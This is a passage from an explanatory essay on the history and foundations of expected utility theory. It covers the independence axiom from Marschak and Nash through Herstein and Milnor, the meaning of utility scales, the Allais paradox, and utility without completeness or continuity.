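If N is L, Postulate IV implies that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either one. Someone who enjoys suspense might rather toss a coin between two equally good holidays than pick one, and this preference violates the postulate. Marschak concluded that his postulates are compatible with gambling but not with "love of danger".

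The same issue of *Econometrica*, for April 1950, contained a second statement of the axiom. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) argued that two people who can both gain from a deal should choose the one that maximizes the product of their gains in utility, counted from what each would have without a deal. In his example, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, which leaves Bill better off by 12 units of utility and Jack by 5. Doubling all of Jack's utilities would double the product for every deal and so leave the best deal unchanged. If utility were only ordinal, the best deal could change with the scale.

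Nash covered the utility theory in about a page. He called lotteries "anticipations". For example, a Mr Smith knows that a coin toss will bring him a Buick or a Cadillac. Nash assumed that people can compare any two anticipations, that their preferences are transitive, that a mixture of equally good anticipations is as good as either, and that if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is as good as B. His fifth assumption is the same substitution rule as Marschak's Postulate IV, and it already implies the one about mixtures of equally good anticipations. Nash wrote, without proof, that these assumptions suffice for a utility function with the averaging property. Strictly, they do not, because the agent who finds all gambles on coffee and water equally good satisfies all five. Adding Marschak's third postulate would make them sufficient, at least when there are finitely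 many outcomes.

Neither Marschak nor Nash claimed to have invented the independence axiom. Marschak had circulated a first version of his paper in 1948 and talked with younger colleagues, among them the statistician Herman Rubin. In a 1949 working paper, Rubin stated independence for weak preference, with "exactly when", which is the form most familiar today. He also dealt with infinitely many outcomes, but published a full version only in 1987. In *Nash was a first to axiomatize expected utility* (2016), Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues conclude from letters and conversations that Nash probably found the condition by himself. Nash told Peter Wakker in 1998 that he had believed the condition was already known, according to Wakker's *Background Material for John Nash's Independent Discovery of Independence* (2015). Von Neumann and Morgenstern had read a draft of Nash's paper, and he thanked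 them for their advice on its presentation.

### Samuelson, Savage and mutually exclusive events

In the spring of 1950, the economist Paul Samuelson was still a severe critic of expected utility (Moscati, 2016, *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*). Two years earlier, Savage and the economist Milton Friedman had used the theory to infer the shape of people's utility for money from their buying both insurance and lottery tickets. Samuelson thought this ridiculous and remarked that "there's as much to be learned about gambling from Dostoyevsky as from Pascal".

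Friedman and Savage had claimed that it was enough for every mixture to rank between its parts. In the letters that followed, Samuelson convinced Savage that this was too weak (V is a counterexample), and Savage acknowledged the correction in print in 1951. Savage persuaded Samuelson that independence was a sound principle of rational choice, though accounts differ on how. Fishburn and Wakker mention an argument about bookmaking, which Samuelson later replaced with one he liked better. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a blog post that draws on Moscati's article, credits a single sentence in one of Savage's letters. Savage wrote that if no possible event makes the consequence of action I better than that of action II, and some possible event makes it worse, then "any sane preferer would prefer II to I".

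Samuelson preferred the argument that von Neumann and Morgenstern had given for (3:B:a) and (3:B:b), that a lottery delivers only one of its outcomes. In *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952), he recalled "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'". *The Early Debates* gives the example of two travel agencies, one offering a ticket to Paris and the other a ticket to London. A customer prefers the Paris ticket. Both agencies then announce that in 20 per cent of cases they will hand out vouchers for London theatres instead of a ticket. This should not reverse her preference. The vouchers would go well with the London ticket, but she cannot receive both, so the vouchers do not make that ticket more useful.

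This removes one reason for violating independence, but others remain. The agent who ranks by V gives B double weight when she evaluates a whole lottery, and she can do this while understanding that she cannot receive both A and B.

Savage's sentence is stronger, but how much it proves depends on what counts as a consequence. If consequences are final outcomes, V meets his standard, because moving some probability from any outcome to a better one always raises V. If a consequence can itself be a lottery, V can violate the standard. For example, a coin toss might bring A on heads under both actions. On tails, action I brings a 49 per cent chance of A with C otherwise, and action II brings B. The agent values that chance at 0.49 and B at 0.5, so action II is better on tails and equally good on heads. But she values action I as a whole at 0.745 and action II at 0.67, so by Savage's standard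 her preference is not sane. She can reply that how good a lottery is on tails may depend on what she could have won on heads, which is exactly the dependence that the independence axiom rules out. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* likewise finds that one can defend a version of independence from very minimal assumptions, but that the versions strong enough to yield expected utility need notably stronger assumptions.

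In 1951 Marschak wrote that people "should" follow the axiom in the sense that a builder should multiply a room's length by its width, not add them, to get the floor area. He did not think the axiom had to fit what people actually do. Evidence about behaviour therefore does not count against it, but objections from people who have thought about it and still reject it can. The French economist Maurice Allais became the best known of these critics after a conference in Paris in May 1952.

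Samuelson named the condition "strong independence", and several authors later credited him with inventing it. Fishburn and Wakker suggest that they did so because an editorial note in *Econometrica* in 1952 attributed it to him, and because he mentioned Dalkey, Marschak and Nash in his own article there without citing the 1950 papers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made a similar attribution in the preface to their third edition in 1953, writing that their discussion of "natural operations" covered "the relevant substrate of the Samuelson-Malinvaud 'independence axiom'". Their claim is mathematically fair, since mixing indifference classes presupposes the axiom. But they had wanted axioms whose meaning a reader could judge directly, and even the third edition does not list this one.

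### Herstein and Milnor's mixture sets

In 1953 the mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor gave the theorem a more abstract form in *An Axiomatic Approach to Measurable Utility*. Their starting point is a mixture set, which is any set with a mixing operation that obeys three rules. For all x and y in the set, and all weights λ and μ from 0 to 1:

- 1x + 0y = x
- λx + (1 − λ)y = (1 − λ)y + λx
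- μ(λx + (1 − λ)y) + (1 − μ)y = λμx + (1 − λμ)y

The last two are (3:C:a) and (3:C:b). But the equals sign now means only that two mixtures are the same object. Two options that an agent likes equally can be different members of the set, so the axioms have to state openly how indifference behaves:

1. The agent has a complete and transitive ranking of the set.
2. For any x, y and z, the weights λ at which λx + (1 − λ)y ≽ z form a closed set, and so do the weights at which z ≽ λx + (1 − λ)y. A closed set contains its own limits. If the mixture is at least as good as z at the weights 0.59, 0.599, 0.5999 and so on, it is at least as good as z at 0.6.
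3. If x ∼ y, then ½x + ½z ∼ ½y + ½z for every z.

These axioms hold exactly when some function U ranks the options as the agent does and has the averaging property U(λx + (1 − λ)y) = λU(x) + (1 − λ)U(y).

The third axiom requires substitution only in even mixtures, but together with the others it yields substitution at every weight. If x ∼ y, then ½x + ½z ∼ ½y + ½z, and mixing both sides evenly with z again gives ¼x + ¾z ∼ ¼y + ¾z. For the weight ¾, ¾x + ¼z is an even mixture of x and ½x + ½z. Replacing x with y in one half, and then ½x + ½z with ½y + ½z in the other, gives an equally good mixture, ¾y + ¼z. Repeating such steps gives substitution at every weight whose denominator is a power of two.

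Continuity extends the result to the remaining weights. Suppose that at the weight ⅓ the mixture containing x were strictly better than the one containing y. By continuity, some option t lies strictly between them. Also by continuity, at all weights close enough to ⅓ the mixture containing x is still better than t and the one containing y is still worse. But some of those weights have a power of two as denominator, and at those weights the two mixtures are equally good, which is a contradiction.

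It remains to show that mixtures rank between their parts. Let x ≻ y, and suppose that αx + (1 − α)y ∼ x for some α strictly between 0 and 1. Putting this mixture in the place of the x inside it gives α²x + (1 − α²)y, which must also be as good as x. So must the mixtures with weights α³, α⁴ and so on. These weights approach 0, so by the second axiom y itself is at least as good as x, contrary to assumption. No such mixture can be better than x either, because mixing it with y would then give one that ties with x. A parallel argument puts every mixture above y. All eight conditions of 1944 now hold for the indifference classes, and the 1947 proof applies to them. (The agent who finds all gambles on coffee and water equally good violates the second axiom. Mixtures with a chance of coffee below 1 are never better than an even gamble, but certain coffee is.)

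Herstein and Milnor wanted to avoid using a topology on the prospects, which defines which prospects are close to each other. Marschak had one because he placed lotteries in ordinary space. Uyanik and Khan (2022) explain in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* that Herstein and Milnor's continuity axiom relies only on closeness between the mixing weights, which are numbers from 0 to 1. The theorem therefore also covers infinitely many outcomes of any sort.

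A drawback is that utility may jump when an outcome changes slightly, for example when a prize grows by a cent. Hosoya (2023), in *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions*, points out that the natural condition against such jumps also forces utility to be bounded, which excludes Bernoulli's logarithm and Cramer's square root. If winning nothing has utility 0 and utility has no upper bound, there are prizes with utilities above 2, 4, 8 and so on. A lottery that gives the nth of these prizes with probability 2^(−n), and nothing otherwise, has an expected utility above 1. Yet as n grows, these lotteries approach the certainty of winning nothing, which has utility 0. Hosoya avoids the problem by imposing the condition separately on each of a series of growing ranges of outcomes.

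Mongin doubted that the greater generality of mixture sets was worth having. The rules allow a set of three elements in which any mixture of x and y is y, any mixture of y and z is z, and any mixture of z and x is x, as in rock, paper, scissors. The theorem holds for this set, but the averaging property gives all three elements the same utility. Mixture sets also assume less about compound lotteries than the full reduction principle does. Take a lottery that pays 3 dollars with probability ¼ and otherwise leads to a second draw, which pays 1 dollar with probability ⅓ and 2 dollars with probability ⅔. Swapping the 1 and the 3 changes none of the final probabilities, but the three rules do not make the two lotteries equal. Mongin saw little gain in this, because a system that can treat such lotteries as different cannot represent a single draw with three possible prizes. He recommended either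 adding a rule that restores full reduction or starting directly from lotteries as lists of probabilities. Some later work has instead generalized further. *Axioms for measuring utility on partial mixture sets* (O'Callaghan, 2018) extends the theorem to sets in which some mixtures are missing, but requires stronger axioms.

### Jensen's version and the computer-checked proofs

The coffee and water agent strictly prefers coffee to water, but when each is mixed with the same gamble between the two, she is indifferent between the mixtures. Jensen's 1967 axiom, that mixing preserves strict preference, excludes her directly, unlike the substitution rule of Marschak and Nash.

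Parsert and Kaliszyk wrote their computer-checked proof in the proof assistant Isabelle, while *From Axioms to Algorithms* uses Lean. A proof assistant checks that a conclusion follows from the axioms as typed, so readers still have to compare those axioms with the classical ones. In the Lean version the continuity axiom is too strong, because it also applies when the middle lottery ties with the best. If L ≻ N and the middle lottery is L itself, the axiom requires some mixture of L and N to be strictly better than L. But by independence, every such mixture is worse than L. As printed, the axioms therefore hold only for an agent indifferent among all lotteries. Restricting the continuity axiom to L ≻ M ≻ N would restore the classical condition.

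## What the theorem says about utility and what it does not

A computer can check that the axioms yield a utility function, but not what the function's numbers mean. Much of the dispute after 1944 was about their meaning, and the word "utility" made it worse because economists had long used it for an amount of satisfaction. Fishburn notes that several writers wished von Neumann and Morgenstern had chosen another term.

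### Reading the scale

Suppose an agent's utilities for three holidays are 10 for camping, 16 for a cottage and 20 for a cruise. Multiplying each number by 3 and subtracting 5 gives 25, 43 and 55, which represent her preferences equally well. The cruise has twice the utility of camping on the first scale and 2.2 times on the second, so it makes no sense to call it twice as good. A zero or negative utility also means nothing by itself. But on both scales, the step from camping to the cottage is 1.5 times the step from the cottage to the cruise.

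This ratio equals the odds of getting the cruise in a gamble that the agent considers exactly as good as the cottage. The gamble gives the cruise with probability 0.6 and camping with probability 0.4, and 0.6/0.4 is 1.5. Any ratio of utility differences corresponds to a fact about gambles in a similar way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave energy as a physical example of a scale like utility, since nothing in mechanics fixes its zero or its unit. Distance is different because it has a natural zero, the distance of a point from itself.

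### Preferences come first

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa listed several common fallacies about utility in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957). One is that a person prefers one gamble to another because it has the higher utility. The cottage is assigned 16 only because the agent finds it as good as the 60 per cent gamble, so the number cannot explain why she does. Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, accordingly calls the 1944 theory a "preference-based version" of expected utility. The theorem does not require an agent to calculate expected utilities before she chooses, though she may.

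Another fallacy on the list is to count risk twice. Suppose someone's utility for x dollars is √x. An even chance of 100 dollars or nothing then has an expected utility of 5, the same as 25 dollars for certain. Her utility function is √x only because she is indifferent in cases like this one, so it already reflects her aversion to risk. Arguing that she should take the 25 dollars because they are safer counts that aversion again.

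Even if utility merely records preferences, the theory yields predictions about new choices. Suppose the agent finds the cruise as good as an even chance of a safari or camping. Then she should find the cottage as good as a 30 per cent chance of the safari with camping otherwise. If she does not, she violates at least one axiom. To the complaint that utility is a verbal definition with no observable consequences, von Neumann and Morgenstern replied that force, mass and charge also start as definitions, and that experience can test them only through the theories built on them.

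Von Neumann and Morgenstern also considered the objection that ordinary people never measure their utilities and act in "a sphere of considerable haziness". They answered that people handle light, heat and muscular effort in the same hazy way, but physicists still had to measure these.

### Strength of preference

Both x and √x rank sure amounts of money in the same order, so only choices among gambles can show that √x rather than x represents a person's preferences. The curvature of √x may therefore mean that each further dollar brings less satisfaction, or only that the person dislikes gambles.

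The utility function that the theorem assigns to a person need not measure that person's satisfaction. Suppose Ben's satisfaction grows with the square root of the money he gets, and he chooses whatever gives the highest average satisfaction. Ann gets the same satisfaction from every dollar, but she is cautious and ranks all gambles for money as Ben does. Both, for example, find 25 dollars as good as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. The theorem therefore assigns √x to both of them, although it measures only Ben's satisfaction. If Ann went by average satisfaction, she would prefer the even chance of 100 dollars to a certain 30 dollars, but she takes the 30.

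In "Classic and Current Notions of 'Measurable Utility'" (1954), Daniel Ellsberg distinguished two meanings of measurable utility. Older economists had meant a quantity of satisfaction that a person could judge without thinking about risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method uses choices among gambles, and Ellsberg saw no reason why the two should give the same numbers. Luce and Raiffa listed confusing them as a fallacy. If the utility of A exceeds that of B by more than the utility of C exceeds that of D, it doesn't follow that the person would rather exchange B for A than D for C.

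Fishburn agreed, and illustrated the point in another work of 1988, the article *Expected utility*, with the equation

u($300) = ½u($0) + ½u($800).

Suppose a person's utility for 300 dollars is halfway between her utilities for nothing and for 800 dollars. For von Neumann and Morgenstern, this means that she is indifferent between 300 dollars and an even chance of 800 dollars or nothing. For Bernoulli, it means that she prefers 300 dollars to nothing as strongly as she prefers 800 dollars to 300, whatever she thinks of gambles.

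The axioms in the 1944 book do not mention strength of preference, though its language understandably led some readers to think that the theory measured it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took a choice of coffee over an even chance of tea or milk as a sign that the step from milk to coffee was larger than the step from coffee to tea. They denied that they had simply assumed that one preference can exceed another, calling this "a complete misunderstanding", and explained in a footnote that they had postulated only the ability to say which of two events is preferable. The economist William Baumol, who helped to clear up the matter, called the result "the cardinal utility which is ordinal".

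If a person has both kinds of utility, *The Ordinal Utility Under Uncertainty and the Measure of Risk Aversion* shows that her utility for gambles is an increasing function of intensity, which guarantees only that the two rank outcomes alike. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Cardinal Utility’ and Risky Choice*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for the two utilities to agree up to a positive affine transformation. When outcomes are sums of money and both functions are continuous, it is enough that whenever she finds a sure sum as good as an even chance of two others, she also judges it to lie midway between them in satisfaction. This is true of Ben but not of Ann.

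Ann satisfies all the axioms, and they do not imply that she should go by average satisfaction. Calling her irrational for not doing so means assuming that rule separately, as Bernoulli did when he defended it with examples from games of chance and insurance.

The issue matters because economists routinely use these numbers to measure how well off people are. In *Welfare vs. Utility*, Dietrich (2022) questions this practice and uses working hypotheses he considers natural to derive a different measure of welfare. His measure is meant to capture intensity, though it too requires only ordinal evidence, such as choices or people's reports of which situation is better for them. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) discuss the promises and limits of "choice-based cardinalism", another attempt to connect cardinal utility with choices.

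### The utility of gambling

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worried that they had proved too much. Mathematicians and economists had long disputed whether people should go by mathematical expectation, and now that rule followed from a few harmless-looking axioms. "Have we not then begged the question?" they asked. In particular, a person might enjoy or dislike the mere act of taking a chance, and mathematical expectation seems to leave no room for this.

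Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered that they had "practically defined" numerical utility as the thing for which taking mathematical expectations is legitimate. They added that nobody can formulate a "specific utility of gambling" without contradiction at this level of the theory, though they granted that this might sound paradoxical.

Suppose an agent values milk at 0 and tea at 1, and gets a thrill worth 0.1 from any gamble whose result is uncertain. A gamble with a 99 per cent chance of tea and a 1 per cent chance of milk is then worth 0.99 + 0.1 = 1.09 to her, so she prefers it to certain tea. This violates axiom (3:B:b), under which any chance of something worse makes a prospect worse. If she instead enjoys each separate draw, she will prefer two draws to one with the same final odds. This violates (3:C:b), the axiom that von Neumann and Morgenstern considered critical.

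Other attitudes to risk do satisfy the axioms, and the theory then represents them as attitudes to outcomes. A man whose utility for x dollars is x² finds a 50% chance of $100, and otherwise nothing, as good as about $71 for certain. He may simply love risk, but the theory describes him as valuing each further dollar more than the last.

The definition is not quite circular, because it applies only to people who obey the axioms, and some do not. But one can't defend expected utility by saying that people should average their utilities, because averaging is part of what "utility" means here. Fellner, in *An Operational Approach to Uncertainty, Utility, and Subjective Probability*, thought that disregarding the utility of gambling simplified the theory but had a serious drawback. He argued that "utility of gambling" sounds innocent but covers people's whole reaction to uncertainty.

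### Comparisons between persons

Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated twice that their method gives no basis for comparing the utilities of different people. Suppose Carla and David have one cup of tea and one glass of milk to divide between them. Each has utility 1 for tea and 0 for milk, so the total is 1 whoever gets the tea. Multiplying David's utilities by 100 represents his preferences equally well, but now the total is 100 if he gets the tea and 1 if Carla does. Neither person's choices among gambles could show which pair of scales is right. Setting everyone's best outcome to 1 and worst to 0 would not solve the problem, because David may care very little about which drink he gets.

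Von Neumann and Morgenstern also scorned the "greatest possible good for the greatest possible number". They considered it self-contradictory to maximize several functions at once, because the point that maximizes one may not maximize another. They said that anyone who means a weighted average should state the weights. Their utility theory does not supply these weights.

Yet most of the book assumes that players can transfer utility to each other like money. Narens and Luce (1983) point out that this assumption brought the problem of comparing different people's utilities into game theory at the same time as expected utility. Nash's bargaining solution avoids the problem because rescaling one person's utilities doesn't change the deal it selects. Making such comparisons requires further information about people. Luce (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of utility for 2 of 3 types of people*,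 adds to the theory of gambles and finds what he considers a natural solution for two of the three types.

### Allais's choices

The theorem shows that if an agent satisfies the axioms, a utility function represents her preferences. Separate arguments are needed to show that people do satisfy the axioms or that they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes the two corresponding uses of expected utility, as a theory of how people make decisions and as a theory of how they should make them.

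Maurice Allais attacked both uses with a pair of choices. The first is between 1 million for certain (A) and a gamble (B) that pays 5 million with probability 0.10, 1 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. The second is between a gamble (C) that pays 1 million with probability 0.11 and a gamble (D) that pays 5 million with probability 0.10. C and D otherwise pay nothing.

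Many people choose A and D. Write u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of the three prizes. Preferring A to B means that

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring D to C means that

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

No utility function fits both choices, however cautious the person is. If u(0) is 0 and u(5) is 1, the first choice requires u(1) to be above 10/11 and the second requires it to be below 10/11.

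Savage himself had chosen as Allais expected. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he replied by imagining a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | 0 | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 million | 0 |

If any ticket from 12 to 100 is drawn, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. If any of the first eleven is drawn, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Savage concluded that he should choose either A and C or B and D. He still preferred A to B, so he switched from D to C and believed he had corrected an error.

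Allais did not think there was an error. In his view, a rational person must have consistent aims and must not turn down a gamble that is better at every level of gain, but may care about how the possible results are spread, and especially about certainty. His formula, given in the article *Expected utility*, starts from a Bernoullian utility, which measures satisfaction without reference to risk, and adds to its average a term that depends on how the possible utilities are distributed around that average.

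A simple version subtracts 3 per cent of the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, from the expected utility. Take 0, 0.9 and 1 as the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million. Then A is worth 0.900 and B about 0.898, while C is worth about 0.0906 and D 0.0910. Moving from A to B introduces risk where there was none, but C is already so risky that moving to D adds little. This penalty is too crude, because someone who applied it would turn down a free one-in-2,000 chance of 5 million. Allais held that the extra term should also depend on how lopsided the spread is.

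Savage's table works well for people who already accept independence and had not noticed that their choices violate it. It is less persuasive to someone who agrees with Allais. To accept the argument, she would have to ignore the last column, but she thinks that column matters because it makes the million certain under A.

Another way to defend expected utility is to describe the outcomes more finely. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than winning nothing when no certain million was on offer. If it has utility −0.2, and the other utilities are 0, 0.9 and 1 as before, B has an expected utility of only 0.899, and an agent who maximizes expected utility chooses both A and D. But the axioms require the agent to rank all lotteries over the outcomes, including one that gives "nothing, after turning down a certain million" to somebody who never had the offer, and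 it is hard to see what such a lottery would be. If one may redescribe outcomes whenever a choice violates an axiom, no choice can count as evidence against the axioms.

The axioms fail as descriptions of behaviour even for modest sums. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered 95 people a choice between 3,000 dollars for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. They also offered them a choice between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. Most people took the certain 3,000 in the first case and the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 in the second. If u(0) = 0, the first choice requires u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000) and the second requires u(3,000) < 0.8u(4,000).

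### Without completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted completeness. In 1944 they wrote that it might be more realistic to allow for people who neither prefer one of two things nor find them equally good, and later that it was "very dubious" whether assuming completeness was appropriate or even convenient. They expected a theory without it to lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but did not develop one.

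Suppose a student cannot compare life as a violinist with life as a lawyer. She is not indifferent between them, because if she were, slightly higher pay for lawyers would make her prefer law, and it does not. Two utility functions together can represent her preferences. The first gives 10 to being a violinist, 5 to being a lawyer and 6 to being a better-paid lawyer, and the second gives them 5, 10 and 11. Both give 0 to unemployment. She prefers one lottery to another if both functions give it a higher expected utility. She therefore prefers being a better-paid lawyer to being a lawyer at the original pay, but has no preference between being a violinist and being a lawyer at either salary. She also prefers certain work as a lawyer to a 40 per cent chance of being a violinist with unemployment otherwise, since the expected utilities are 5 against 4 on the first function and 10 against 2 on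 the second.

Robert Aumann gave the first systematic treatment of utility without completeness in 1962, and found the axiom "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". He proved that, under suitable conditions, there is still a single utility function whose expected value is higher for one lottery than for another whenever the agent strictly prefers the first. But this function does not determine the agent's preferences, because it also ranks options that the agent does not, such as the violinist and the lawyer.

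A set of functions can avoid this loss if L ≽ M holds exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as high an expected utility as M. In *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) study when such a set exists. They keep transitivity and independence, and work with mixture spaces, which obey somewhat stricter rules than Herstein and Milnor's mixture sets. Herstein and Milnor's continuity axiom is necessary for such a set to exist. It is also sufficient if the space has countably many dimensions, as it does when there are finitely many outcomes.

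However, in every space with uncountably many dimensions, some ranking satisfies all these axioms but has no such set. McCarthy and colleagues can rule out these cases by adding a condition on the gaps between options that the agent ranks. Roughly, there must be a countable list of gaps such that every other gap is at most a finite multiple of one on the list.

### Without continuity

Consider again the agent who must weigh a second cup of coffee against a chance of death. Without continuity, she may refuse every such chance, however small. No real-valued utility can represent this. Preferring one certain cup to any gamble with a chance p of death and two cups otherwise would require

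u(one cup) > p·u(death) + (1 − p)·u(two cups)

for every p above 0. As p shrinks, the right-hand side approaches u(two cups), so one cup would have to be at least as good as two.

Pairs of numbers can represent these preferences. Death gets the pair (−1, 0), one cup (0, 1) and two cups (0, 2), and a gamble gets the probability-weighted average of each position. The agent compares the first numbers and uses the second only to break a tie, much as a dictionary orders words. A one-in-a-billion chance of death makes the first number slightly negative, so the gamble ranks below one safe cup. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence can always be represented by lexicographic utilities like these, though they may need more than two numbers.

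Herzberg's *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (2009) gives a simpler proof for a special case. It applies the classical theorem to ordinary outcomes, then adds a position for each outcome so good that any chance of getting it is better than everything ranked below it. Its examples include Pascal's wager, where the prize is salvation, and a general who would risk nearly everything to win a war and would risk all his supplies to save his men.

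The drawback is that lower positions rarely affect the choice. Walking to the café carries a slightly different risk of death from staying at home, and the agent in the coffee example chooses based on that difference alone, however good the coffee is.
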